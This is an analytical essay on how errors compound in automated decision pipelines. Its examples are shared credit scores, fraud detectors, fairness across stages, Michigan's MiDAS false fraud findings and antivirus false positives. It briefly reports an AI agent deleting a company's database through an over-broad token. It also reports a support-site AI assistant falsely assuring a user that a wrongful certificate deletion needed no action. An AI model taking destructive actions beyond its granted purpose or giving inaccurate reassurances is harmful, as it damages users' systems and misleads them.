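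| | Wrongly refused by each bank | Wrongly refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate scores, 20% error rate** | 2,000 | About 3 |
| **Separate scores, 10% error rate** | 1,000 | Fewer than 1 |
| **One shared score, 10% error rate** | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With separate scores and a 20% error rate, the chance that all five banks refuse the same good customer is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. That chance rises to the full error rate if the banks share one score. If they switched to a shared score that made half as many mistakes, each bank would turn away 1,000 fewer of every 10,000 good customers, but the number who could not borrow from any of the five would rise from about three to 1,000.

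No single bank would see the harm from a shared score in its own records. If it switched from its own score to an equally accurate shared one, it would turn away the same number of good customers as before. But each of those customers might lose $100 in inconvenience if another bank would lend, and $20,000 if none would. A bank that assumed its rivals would lend would use $100 as the applicant's loss when calculating the earlier bound on total loss, and that figure is far too low if they all use the same score.

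Real lenders fall between the extremes in the table. Even banks with different formulas may read the same credit report, so their errors are not independent. Those that use the same score may still set different cut-offs or ask for other evidence. According to the finding in the SCHUFA case, banks in Germany refuse nearly all low scorers, which suggests that trying a second bank that uses the same score may not help those applicants much.

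Exclusion from credit is a familiar and predictable harm, as a defender of the containment claim could point out, but predicting it requires someone to look at all the banks together. The credit agency is better placed to do this than any of its clients. A shared score also lets the agency correct a mistake once for every bank, whereas five separate mistakes may need five complaints.

Banks can keep the shared score and still reduce the danger by also using their own information, much as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. An applicant with an undeservedly low score needs only one bank to look at her payslips and decide to lend.

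## What happens to errors and guarantees when scores are chained

An applicant to five banks needs only one of them to approve her, but in a pipeline each stage handles only what the previous one passes on. A later stage may correct earlier mistakes, repeat them or attach more serious consequences to them.

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones, so it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. The detector is right about 94.9% of all claims, yet 73% of the claims it flags are honest, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1.

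### A second look at the same people

The agency could send the flagged claims to a second check of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the detector's. This check would again flag 1,620 of the guilty claimants but only 245 of the innocent ones, so 13% of the remaining flags would be wrong. It would also miss 180 guilty claimants, in addition to the 200 the detector had already missed.

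Alternatively, the agency could write to everyone with a flag and convict whoever fails to reply. If 60% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent do not reply, it convicts 1,080 guilty and 2,940 innocent people. Fewer innocent people are convicted than if the agency had convicted everyone with a flag, but they still make up 73% of those convicted. Releasing 40% of the flagged claimants by lottery would, on average, give the same result.

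Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains the difference:

odds of guilt after a stage = odds before it × (share of the guilty it keeps / share of the innocent it keeps)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For the detector it is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises the odds of guilt from 0.02 to 0.37. An independent second check multiplies them by 18 again, to 6.6. For the letters the ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the odds stay where they were. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, gives the equivalent formula for someone who tests positive on n independent tests:

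share of flags that are right = aⁿφ / (aⁿφ + (1 − b)ⁿ(1 − φ))

Here φ is the share of claims that are fraudulent, a is the share of fraud each check catches, and b is the share of honest claims it clears. With three checks, fewer than 1% of the flags would be wrong.

A likelihood ratio below 1 raises the share of innocent people among those convicted. This could happen because fraudsters may watch for the agency's letters, while innocent people may have moved house since they claimed. If 50% of the guilty and 70% of the innocent fail to reply, 79% of the people the agency convicts are innocent.

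Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the agency ran the same detector on the same records again, it would get the same 6,700 flags. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives formulas for two tests whose errors overlap. In the agency's case, the chance that both checks flag an honest claim is

(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) + c

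where c is the covariance, a measure of how far the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. With independent checks c is zero and the chance is 0.25%. If the second check repeats every false alarm, the chance is 5%, as it was after one check.

When a medical test is repeated, many of its errors can recur. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those tested positive again, compared with about 11 expected if the two results were independent. Requiring two positive results lowered the share of positives that were false alarms only from 93% to 89%, though this estimate is rough because just ten patients had cancer.

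The table compares possible second stages for the agency, including one that repeats half of the detector's false alarms, much as the stool test did.

| Second stage | Guilty people still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% |
| **Independent check** | 1,620 | 245 | 13% |
| **Check that repeats half the false alarms** | 1,620 | 2,450 | 60% |
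| **Same detector, same records** | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% |
| **No reply: 60% of both groups** | 1,080 | 2,940 | 73% |
| **No reply: 50% of guilty, 70% of innocent** | 900 | 3,430 | 79% |

A later stage reduces the share of wrong flags only if it brings new information that helps to tell guilty people from innocent ones among those already flagged. A payslip might do this, and the county records that hotline staff in Allegheny County could look up did so when the risk score was faulty.

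A second language model may add less information than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

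Kim and colleagues' figure comes from exam questions and doesn't measure how often a second model fails when the first one has. It can't replace the "half" in the table, but it is a reason not to assume that the models fail independently.

### How errors travel

The same errors can produce a low or high error rate depending on what they are divided by. The detector's 4,900 false alarms are 5% of honest claims but 73% of flags. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to systems in which a cheap language model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. If a stage answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets two wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it adds only two percentage points to the system's error rate. Because no two stages answer the same question, these contributions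 add up exactly, so a developer can divide a total error allowance among the stages. The paper's main comparison allows wrong answers on up to 45% of questions, an error rate few agencies could accept.

Errors don't simply add up when each stage does a calculation on the previous stage's result. Suppose one program overestimates a claimant's income by $10 a week, the next multiplies it by 52 to work out a year's overpayment, and a third adds a 50% penalty. The $10 error becomes $780. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives the general bound:

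final error ≤ Σ εₖ × Lₖ₊₁ × … × Lₙ

The sum runs over the stages, where εₖ is the most that stage k can get wrong by itself and each L is the most that a later stage can magnify an error it receives, here 52 and then 1.5. If no stage magnifies errors, they only add up, as *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) also shows. A cut-off can magnify errors without limit. If the agency stops payments to anyone with an estimated income above $400 a week, an error of one cent can cost a claimant the whole benefit.

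Guarantees on error rates also weaken along a chain. Suppose three programs match a claimant's records, estimate income and calculate the debt, and each is wrong in at most 10% of cases. If a correct result needs all three to be right, up to 30% of cases may contain an error. The figure is 27% if the errors are independent and 10% if they all fall on the same claimants. Li (2026) proves in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that overlapping errors make a chain like this more reliable but weaken redundant checks, where a mistake gets through only if every check makes it. The agency's second look at flagged claims is a redundant check, so overlapping errors make it less reliable.

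A guarantee may also stop holding when the mix of cases changes, and an earlier stage changes the mix. Fraudulent claims make up 2% of all claims but 27% of those that reach the agency's second check. Li tested a more drastic change with programs that classify network traffic. Each program returns a set of labels designed to include the right one about 90% of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, the set missed the right label every time, usually because it was empty. In some of these tests, the program's single best guess was still right 78% of the time.

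Few studies measure how many early errors carry through to the final result. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) measures this for a system that searches a dashboard of charts, first picking out a chart and then finding the relevant spot in it. The first stage made 38 mistakes, and 24 of them (63%) led to a wrong final result. The first stage was right in another 376 cases, but the final result was wrong in 150 of them, including 15 where both stages were right by their own tests. This can happen because the first stage passes if the area it selects overlaps enough with the chart, even if it cuts off the spot that the second stage has to find.

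Outside such experiments, tracing an error to its source is difficult. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) has to estimate statistically which errors began in a stage and which came from the previous one, because the error records don't include this information.

### Two fair stages, one unfair pipeline

Fairness researchers have worked out in most detail how stages that pass their own tests can fail together. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment:

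|chance of the outcome for u − chance for v| ≤ D(u, v)

D(u, v) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the task. If two claimants differ by 0.02, their chances of an investigation may differ by at most two percentage points.

In the paper's simplest example, the first stage divides people into fixed groups and picks one group at random. The second stage gives everyone in that group a 1 if it is one particular group, and a 0 otherwise. The benefits agency could do this by dividing its 6,700 flagged claimants into 67 batches of 100 and drawing one batch to investigate. The inspectors would stop the benefits of everyone in the batch if it was batch 12, and of no one if it was any other batch.

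An auditor of the first stage would find that every claimant had the same chance of selection, 1 in 67. An auditor of the second would find that the inspectors treated everyone in the chosen batch alike, so both stages would pass perfectly. But after selection, a claimant in batch 12 is certain to lose the benefit, while an identical claimant in batch 13 would have been certain to keep it. Neither auditor compares these two people, because they are never in the same batch.

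The gap is much smaller when measured before the draw, with a 1 in 67 chance of losing the benefit compared with no chance. Dwork and colleagues treat the overall chance and the chance after selection as separate standards. They suggest that the chance after selection matters more when the stages are far apart, as with hiring and a later promotion, and that the overall chance may be enough when one stage immediately follows the other.

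Less artificial pipelines have the same problem. The paper compares two teams of five under two bonus schemes. One scheme gives each team 100 units and divides them so that better-qualified members get more. The other gives everyone in a team the same bonus, based on the team's average qualification.

| | Team | Qualification | Share of a fixed pool | Equal bonus within the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
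| **Alice** | 1 | 0.8 | 35 | 60 |
| **Bob** | 1 | 0.7 | 25 | 60 |
| **Frank** | 2 | 0.8 | 57 | 40 |
| **George** | 2 | 0.6 | 36 | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Frank gets more from the fixed pool because his team is weaker. George even gets more than Bob. Under equal bonuses, Alice does better than Frank.

A well-meaning employer might therefore put talented minority staff in the same team so that they can support each other. This reduces their chances of promotion if only the best person in each team moves up. Spreading them among weaker teams solves that problem but lowers their pay if members of a team get equal bonuses. Whether a way of forming teams is fair depends on what the company does with the teams afterwards. Comparing the teams' average quality isn't enough to judge fairness, because an employer can build equally good teams in which almost every minority member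 works beside a slightly better-qualified majority colleague.

One weakness of auditing only the final result is that fewer cases may be available to test. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published program that screens TikTok videos for child safety and tested it on 790 clips. The program reads only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's speech and on-screen text. A typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text and an English one 76%, a statistically significant difference. At the final decision, the largest gap in the rate of wrongly flagged safe clips was eight percentage points, but it was based on only 58 clips and could easily be due to chance. They did not show that the missing text changed any decision. But an audit of decisions alone would have found no significant difference, which auditors might have taken as evidence that the program was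 fair.

### When guarantees carry over

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that fairness ratios multiply across stages if the ratio at the second stage compares only people who passed the first. The paper studies hiring in two stages, an interview and a job offer, and compares qualified applicants from a minority and a majority group. If minority applicants are (1 + ε) times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, and minority interviewees are (1 + δ) times as likely as majority interviewees to get the job, then minority applicants are (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as likely to be hired overall. An advantage of three to one at the interview stage and a disadvantage of one to three at the job offer stage would cancel out.

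The condition is that, at both stages, "qualified" means qualified for the job. An interview panel may instead look for a good CV, which some people who could do the job don't have.

The benefits agency could make the same mistake. Suppose it receives claims from 1,000 honest people in each of two groups, and that 900 in the first group and 600 in the second have complete paperwork. The first stage passes 90% of the complete claims from each group and rejects all others. The second approves 90% of the honest claims that reach it. Each stage treats the groups equally by its own standard, but the agency pays 729 honest people in the first group and only 486 in the second. The second stage can't help the 460 honest people in the second group whose claims never reach it. The agency would have seen the gap at the first stage if it had measured the share of honest claimants who passed, which was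 81% in the first group and 54% in the second.

*Fairness Under Composition*, by Dwork and Ilvento (2018), covers systems in which several fair decisions affect the same person. One case is a process in which a person succeeds if at least one decision goes their way, such as applying to several colleges. The same mathematics applies if the agency penalises anyone flagged by at least one of its checks. Suppose two similar claimants have a 5% and a 6% chance of a flag on each of ten independent checks. Their chances of at least one flag are 40% and 46%, so a permissible gap of one percentage point on each check becomes a gap of six points across all ten.

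The gap doesn't always grow. If two checks each flag one claimant 50% of the time and the other 51%, their chances of at least one flag are 75% and 75.99%, so the gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.99. Dwork and Ilvento prove that if everyone already has at least a 50% chance of one positive result, adding another fair decision that gives everyone at least a 50% chance keeps the system fair. This result is more useful for college admissions than for fraud detection, where most people should have a very low chance of being flagged.

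Competition between decisions causes a different failure. Suppose two equally qualified people might see a job advertisement on a website, but a seller of household goods outbids the employer whenever both want the same slot. If the employer bids for each person 50% of the time, while the seller bids for the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, the first sees the job 10% of the time and the second 40%. Dwork and Ilvento's simple remedy is to choose an advertiser at random first and let only that one decide whether to bid. With even odds, both people see the job 25% of the time, but some slots stay empty.

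Dwork and colleagues propose designing the first stage of a pipeline to work with a family of possible second stages. Testing the pipeline as a single unit could catch much of the unfairness, but it would give little guidance on designing each part. An employer who later changed its bonus scheme would also have to start again. Under the proposal, the designers of the first stage need to know the largest difference between the scores that any permitted second stage could give two people from two given groups. They then have to give similar people similar chances of ending up in groups that the second stage will treat alike.

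The paper gives methods for two kinds of second stage. If swapping one member of a group for a similar person never changes the treatment much, the first stage can select people almost independently of one another. It puts each person in a pool with some probability, which is similar for similar people, and then draws the group at random from the pool. If the second stage depends only on how many people of each quality level are in the group, the first stage can set those numbers and then choose fairly within each level.

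The inspectors who punish only batch 12 would break the swapping rule, so the agency would have to both forbid their policy and change how it forms batches. For some policies, no first stage can make the pipeline fair. The method also assumes that somebody can say how similar any two people are.

Even a fair pipeline can be wrong about most of the people it penalises. If every flagged claimant has the same 60% chance of failing to reply, and those who don't reply are convicted, then similar people have the same chance of conviction, but 73% of those convicted are innocent.

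### What a flag can bring about

Chaining doesn't change what each stage can output. The agency's detector returns "flag" or "no flag" whether a clerk reads the claim next or a program convicts the claimant. Its error rates also stay the same, so a test report on it would be identical in both cases. But the later stages determine what a flag can lead to.

If a clerk spends 20 minutes on each flagged claim and correctly clears every honest one, the agency spends about 1,630 hours on the 4,900 false alarms and the honest claimants lose nothing. If the agency instead convicts everyone who doesn't reply and fines them $5,000 each, the same detector's mistakes cost 2,940 innocent people a total of $14.7 million. If another department then raises the fine to $10,000, the most a single false alarm can cost a claimant doubles, even though the detector hasn't changed.

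The earlier bound on total loss, the number of cases times the largest loss in any one of them, still holds for a pipeline. But the largest loss depends on the endpoint and everything leading to it, so nobody can find it by studying the first stage alone. Premise 1 of the containment claim still holds after chaining, since every stage has a fixed set of outputs. Premise 3 holds only if somebody knows what all the later stages do with those outputs, and a detector's developers may not control this or even know about it. Li describes security systems that first classify network traffic, then identify the type of attack, and may then block or quarantine something automatically. With that last step, a wrong label from the first classifier can cut off a legitimate user, even though the classifier's set of labels hasn't changed. A flag can likewise lead to a fine, as in Michigan's unemployment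 system, or to a deleted file, as with antivirus software.

A stage can add consequences without adding information. The letters, for example, turn a flag into a conviction but give the agency no information about who is guilty. If every later stage receives only the flag, those stages cannot separate the 1,800 guilty claimants from the 4,900 innocent ones, however many stages there are.

Later stages can also limit the damage. If the agency capped automatic fines at $100 and required an inspector to check payslips before imposing a larger one, the 2,940 innocent people who didn't reply would lose at most $294,000 in total to fines that no human had reviewed.

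## Automated pipelines that turned flags into harm

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency did much the same thing as the imaginary benefits agency that convicts people for not answering a letter. Its program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), could take a case from a mismatch in wage records to a seized tax refund without anyone at the agency looking at it. Antivirus software has a shorter pipeline, which labels a file malicious and then removes it. Both pipelines test premise 3 of the containment claim, that a decision has a short list of options and the people responsible know what each one does.

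### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

*Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest account of the stages. The order came in a lawsuit by five people whom the agency had found guilty of fraud. MiDAS first compared the wages employers reported for each claimant with the benefits the claimant had received. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency asked them for a weekly breakdown. If an employer didn't supply one, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks.

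Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes how an automated system spread Kevin Grifka's earnings over weeks when he had no job. Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February. The system divided that amount by the 13 weeks in the quarter, which came to about $723.62 a week until the end of March, so he appeared to have been working while he claimed benefits. A mismatch could also concern why somebody had left a job. If the employer reported that a worker had quit and the worker reported a layoff, the system treated the employer's report as correct, according to a lawyer who helped hundreds of the accused.

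MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen to go paperless got an email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. The program searched six years of claims, so many of these people had stopped receiving benefits long before and had little reason to check. The questionnaire asked whether they had intentionally given false information. It also asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits, and gave eight answers to choose from.

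If no reply came within 10 days, or 14 days by post, MiDAS issued a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose "I needed the money" or answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, even if the claimant had denied giving false information on purpose.

The penalty for a first finding was twice the overpayment if that was under $500, and four times the overpayment otherwise. Someone supposedly overpaid by $499 owed $1,497 in total, and someone supposedly overpaid by $500 owed $2,500. Interest added 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, got a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She said she had not known about the questionnaire, although records show that someone checked her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding.

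Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent them a demand for payment. If they didn't pay, it sent instructions to the state and federal tax authorities to hand over their refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages.

MiDAS made its flags and findings with fixed rules, which the court calls "logic trees", rather than a score learned from data. This makes Michigan an easy test for the containment claim, because anyone who read the rule for dividing wages could have worked out what it would do to Grifka, whereas a learned model may make mistakes that its designers can't find by reading it. A learned score might have let the agency investigate the most suspicious cases first, but it wouldn't necessarily have been more accurate. Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted in Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*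 (2026), notes that real fraud is rare, so programmers have little good data for building a detector. A better flag would also have left in place the rule that anyone who didn't respond was guilty.

### How many findings were wrong

The state accused 49,910 people, some more than once, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 93% rate of false accusations that many news reports cite comes from an earlier, smaller review, described in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), and applies only to cases the computer had decided.

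| Review | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **First review (2016)** | 22,427 decided by computer | 93% |
| **Final review (2017)** | 40,195 decided by computer | 85% |
| **Final review (2017)** | 22,589 passed to an investigator | 44% |

Overall, the final review reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%, and led to $20.8 million in refunds. It excluded 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

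In most of the reversals in the final review, the state concluded that claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. They still owed the overpayment, but not the penalty of up to four times as much. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, whatever the claimant had done. The percentages therefore measure how often the agency lacked grounds for a finding of fraud, which may differ from how many of the accused were innocent.

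The 44% reversal rate shows that involving staff did not make the findings reliable. Staff could carry out most stages themselves, but they decided cases using the same logic trees as the program, and they could also repeat its mistakes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. An investigator who trusted the average would have thought it proved that the claimant had been working. It is hard to say how much the staff helped, because their cases may have differed from those the computer decided alone.

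The accounts also differ on how many cases were handled without human involvement. According to the final review, computers decided 64% of cases, but the court reports an agency estimate that about 14.8% of findings may have come from "auto-adjudication", a term the parties used inconsistently.

The agency switched off automatic findings of fraud in August 2015. In a 2017 federal settlement, it agreed to keep several reforms (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). They include sending findings by post as well as email, getting wage records that show which week the claimant earned the money, and delaying collection while an appeal is pending.

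A second lawsuit, in the state courts, led to a $20 million settlement. The State of Michigan (2022) announced it after the state's Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts their number at about 3,000, an average of roughly $6,700 each.

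### Harm outside the benefits decision

Carmelita Colvin received a letter in 2014 demanding more than $13,000. Her former employer had reported that she quit, and admitted years later that the report was based on second-hand accounts from two other workers. In the meantime, Colvin finished a degree in criminal justice and applied for a job at a county sheriff's office, which turned her down because of the fraud charge and the debt. A judge dismissed the charge in early 2020.

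Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation against him when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. Undark reports that he declared bankruptcy, went without some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement. He eventually won his appeal and got most of the money back.

More than a thousand of the accused filed for bankruptcy, according to Undark. Carr also reports foreclosures, repossessed vehicles and people who could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, writes that some were still failing credit checks years later. It is unclear how much of this MiDAS caused, since people who have lost a job are more likely to go bankrupt anyway, but in Colvin's and Russell's cases the link is direct.

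Employers, landlords and lenders refused people jobs, leases and loans because of a fraud finding, a debt or the damage these had done to the person's finances. MiDAS was not programmed to make any of these refusals. The agency's pipeline ended with the collection of money, but other organisations went on to use the finding in their own decisions, and a later refund did not reverse those decisions.

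### What the agency could have listed

Someone who read the design of MiDAS could have foreseen most of the errors, and there was a chance to stop them at each stage.

| Stage | How it could go wrong | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching wages** | The program spreads wages over weeks when the person was out of work | Requiring weekly figures before raising a flag |
| **Questionnaire** | The claimant never sees it | Checking for returned post and unopened accounts |
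| **Finding of fraud** | Silence or an honest answer counts as intent | Having a person look for evidence of intent |
| **Appeal** | The 30 days run out before the claimant hears of the finding | Telling people that they could appeal late for good cause |
| **Collection** | The claimant complains but nobody can act | Letting collections staff pause a debt |

The agency's own notices and letters listed the penalty, interest, tax seizures and garnished wages that a claimant could face because of MiDAS. The agency also knew that some claimants would go bankrupt. In 2014 it assigned one of its units to handle bankruptcies, mainly to track the debts and pass files to the state's lawyers.

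There is less evidence that anyone listed the ways an innocent person could end up with such a debt. The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reports that Susan Easton, who worked on the team that drafted the forms, could not recall any discussion of whether they gave claimants a fair process. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that the advice "went unheeded", though it is unclear which director received it. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, said of MiDAS that "it did what we thought it was to do". She had it switched off after staff told her that it was finding fraud too often.

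Those staff might have caught more of the errors if the designers had not set out to reduce their influence. CSG, a contractor on the project, recommended automation partly because staff thought fraud findings were too punitive and were reluctant to make them. According to Undark, the agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims.

A claimant who discovered a mistake had little chance of reaching someone who could correct it. The head of the collections unit had no power to stop a collection, and her staff told callers with questions about a finding to hang up and call customer service. The state auditor found that in one month of 2014 the agency left unanswered about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls made to its line during business hours.

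The agency had a financial reason not to check its findings too closely, much as in the Dutch benefits case. Penalties and interest went into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. A table of the agency's own gains and losses, like the lender's, would have counted some false findings as income.

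### The McAfee update

Antivirus companies regularly send their customers descriptions of new malware. The program on each computer compares files with these descriptions and can quarantine a match by moving it somewhere it can't run. Nobody has to approve this, because a virus could do a lot of damage while a person was deciding.

In April 2010, McAfee released an update aimed at a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues*, an alert from the US government's computer security team, reports that the update mistook svchost.exe, a core part of Windows, for the virus on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. When McAfee's program quarantined the file, the computers restarted repeatedly. Many also lost their network connection, so they couldn't download the corrected update.

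The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* names Kansas City's police department, the University of Kansas Hospital and about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island among the victims. McAfee said the update affected less than half of one per cent of its business customers but never disclosed the number of computers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000. One security executive estimated that each machine would take 30 minutes to repair by hand, so repairing 300,000 would take about 150,000 hours.

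McAfee tested updates for faults before releasing them, but said that a recent change to its testing environment had let this one through. The standard remedy was to use whitelists, lists of legitimate files that a program must not treat as malware, and antivirus companies were already making more use of them. The Register could not establish whether McAfee had failed to apply its whitelist or the whitelist had failed to work.

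Some of the harm was harder to predict. Criminals filled search results with links to fake security software, which put people at risk when they searched for a way to fix their computers.

### The Defender update

Sixteen years later, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, made a similar mistake. It flagged two root certificates from the company DigiCert as a trojan, a kind of malware that poses as something harmless. Windows uses root certificates to decide which other certificates, and so which websites and programs, are genuine. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*, a notice from a government security team, names them as DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4, and warns that removing them could disrupt checks on secure connections and signed software.

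Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates after a security incident, including several connected with a malware campaign. Microsoft responded on 30 April by adding detection rules to protect its customers, but made them too broad. In a statement quoted by Underhill, Microsoft said it had found alerts "mistakenly triggered" and had updated the logic behind them. Hanspal (2026), writing for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, says that DigiCert's certificates remained secure and that updating Defender should restore any it had removed.

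On 3 May, Sandlund (2026), in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, asked on Microsoft's support site whether the alert was a false positive. A volunteer moderator replied less than four hours later that a new update had fixed the problem. Hussain (2026), in a separate post, *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected*, asked why Defender had deleted the certificates. The site's AI assistant answered within 20 seconds that the deletion was expected and no further action was needed. Another user confirmed on DigiCert's website that the certificate was genuine and posted the correct answer 44 minutes after the question. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that answer the next day.

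| | McAfee, 2010 | Microsoft Defender, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the program removed** | A core Windows file | Two root certificates |
| **Effect on the computer** | Constant restarts, often with no network | Possible failure to recognise genuine websites and programs |
| **Reported damage** | Computers out of action in hospitals, police departments and companies | Disrupted trust checks and some needless rebuilds of whole systems |
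| **Repair** | Largely by hand, about 30 minutes per computer | An update that restored the certificates |

Defender's error was much easier to repair, mainly because the affected computers could still receive updates. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) calls the fix "easy". But some organisations had already mistaken the alert for a real infection and rebuilt their systems from scratch, which no later update could undo.

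Microsoft could have foreseen this error too. The user who worked out what had happened needed only the list of root certificates that DigiCert publishes. An automatic comparison with that list before the release, or before each deletion, would have caught the mistake. Neither Microsoft in its statement nor the moderator in their answer explained what checks the update went through.

### Were the endpoints known?

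A supporter of the containment claim can reply that every action these systems could take was known before they went live. MiDAS could send letters, add penalties and collect money, and the antivirus programs could quarantine or delete files. On this view, the harm was foreseeable, and the fault lay with people who did not prepare for it.

The reply is strong for the last automatic step. At PocketOS, the company whose database an AI agent deleted, nobody knew that the token allowed the deletion. In Michigan, the agency had approved the whole process, from a missing response to garnished wages. An error in the wage-matching rule could not have made MiDAS delete a database or buy a plane ticket.

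The same action can have very different effects on different files. Quarantining an old holiday photo does little damage, but quarantining svchost.exe can stop a hospital's computers from working. An antivirus program may have only a few responses, but it applies them to files on millions of computers, and its maker doesn't know what most of those files are for. In this respect it resembles an agent with an open-ended action space, although it can't combine its actions into a plan. The maker can reduce the danger with a whitelist, which only has to include the files that must never be quarantined.

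The reply is weaker for harm that passed through other organisations. An official could have guessed that somebody might lose a job over a fraud finding, and that people with a large unexpected debt might lose their homes or cut back on medical care. Listing these harms would have been useful, but the agency still couldn't have worked out how often they would happen or the most a claimant might lose, even though it could work out the most it would charge.

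Premise 3 also requires that the people responsible actually foresee the harm, not just that they could have. In Michigan, the lawyer who objected to the decision trees seems to have understood the danger, but the director who could have changed them testified that she was unaware of any issues with the system. The containment claim is right that the owners of such a pipeline can find most of its immediate errors in advance, but that ability protects no one if they don't look, or if the people who notice a problem can't stop the program.

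Foreseeable errors are easier to prevent once somebody decides to act. Michigan could end the automatic findings without a better detector by having trained staff decide whether a flag should lead to a penalty. According to Kohl, the US Department of Labor has since issued guidance that prevents states from making such determinations without human review. The guidance did not help everyone MiDAS had already accused. Kohl, who represented some of them, wrote that the state agency was still garnishing the wages of people who had missed the 30-day deadline, even if they had never received the decision.

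## Is a pipeline of scores an agent?

MiDAS could accuse people of fraud, fine them and claim their tax refunds without anyone's approval. By some definitions, this makes it an agent. A standard definition quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) is an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". MiDAS read wage records, responded to mismatches and collected money. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) lists "automated workflow systems" as agentic, alongside language models that can search the web. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which excludes MiDAS because an agent must be able to make plans that suit its circumstances and MiDAS made none.

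It is more useful to ask which features of agents make their errors hard to foresee, and whether an automatic pipeline has them, than to choose a definition of "agent". A definition doesn't settle how far a system's errors can reach.

### Four marks of agency

Chan and colleagues describe four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. The table applies them to MiDAS and to an agent that has to fix failing tests.

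| Mark | What it measures | MiDAS | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underspecification** | How far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it | Low: fixed rules set every step | High: the user asks only for working code |
| **Directness of impact** | How far it affects the world with no person in between | High | High, unless it has to ask first |
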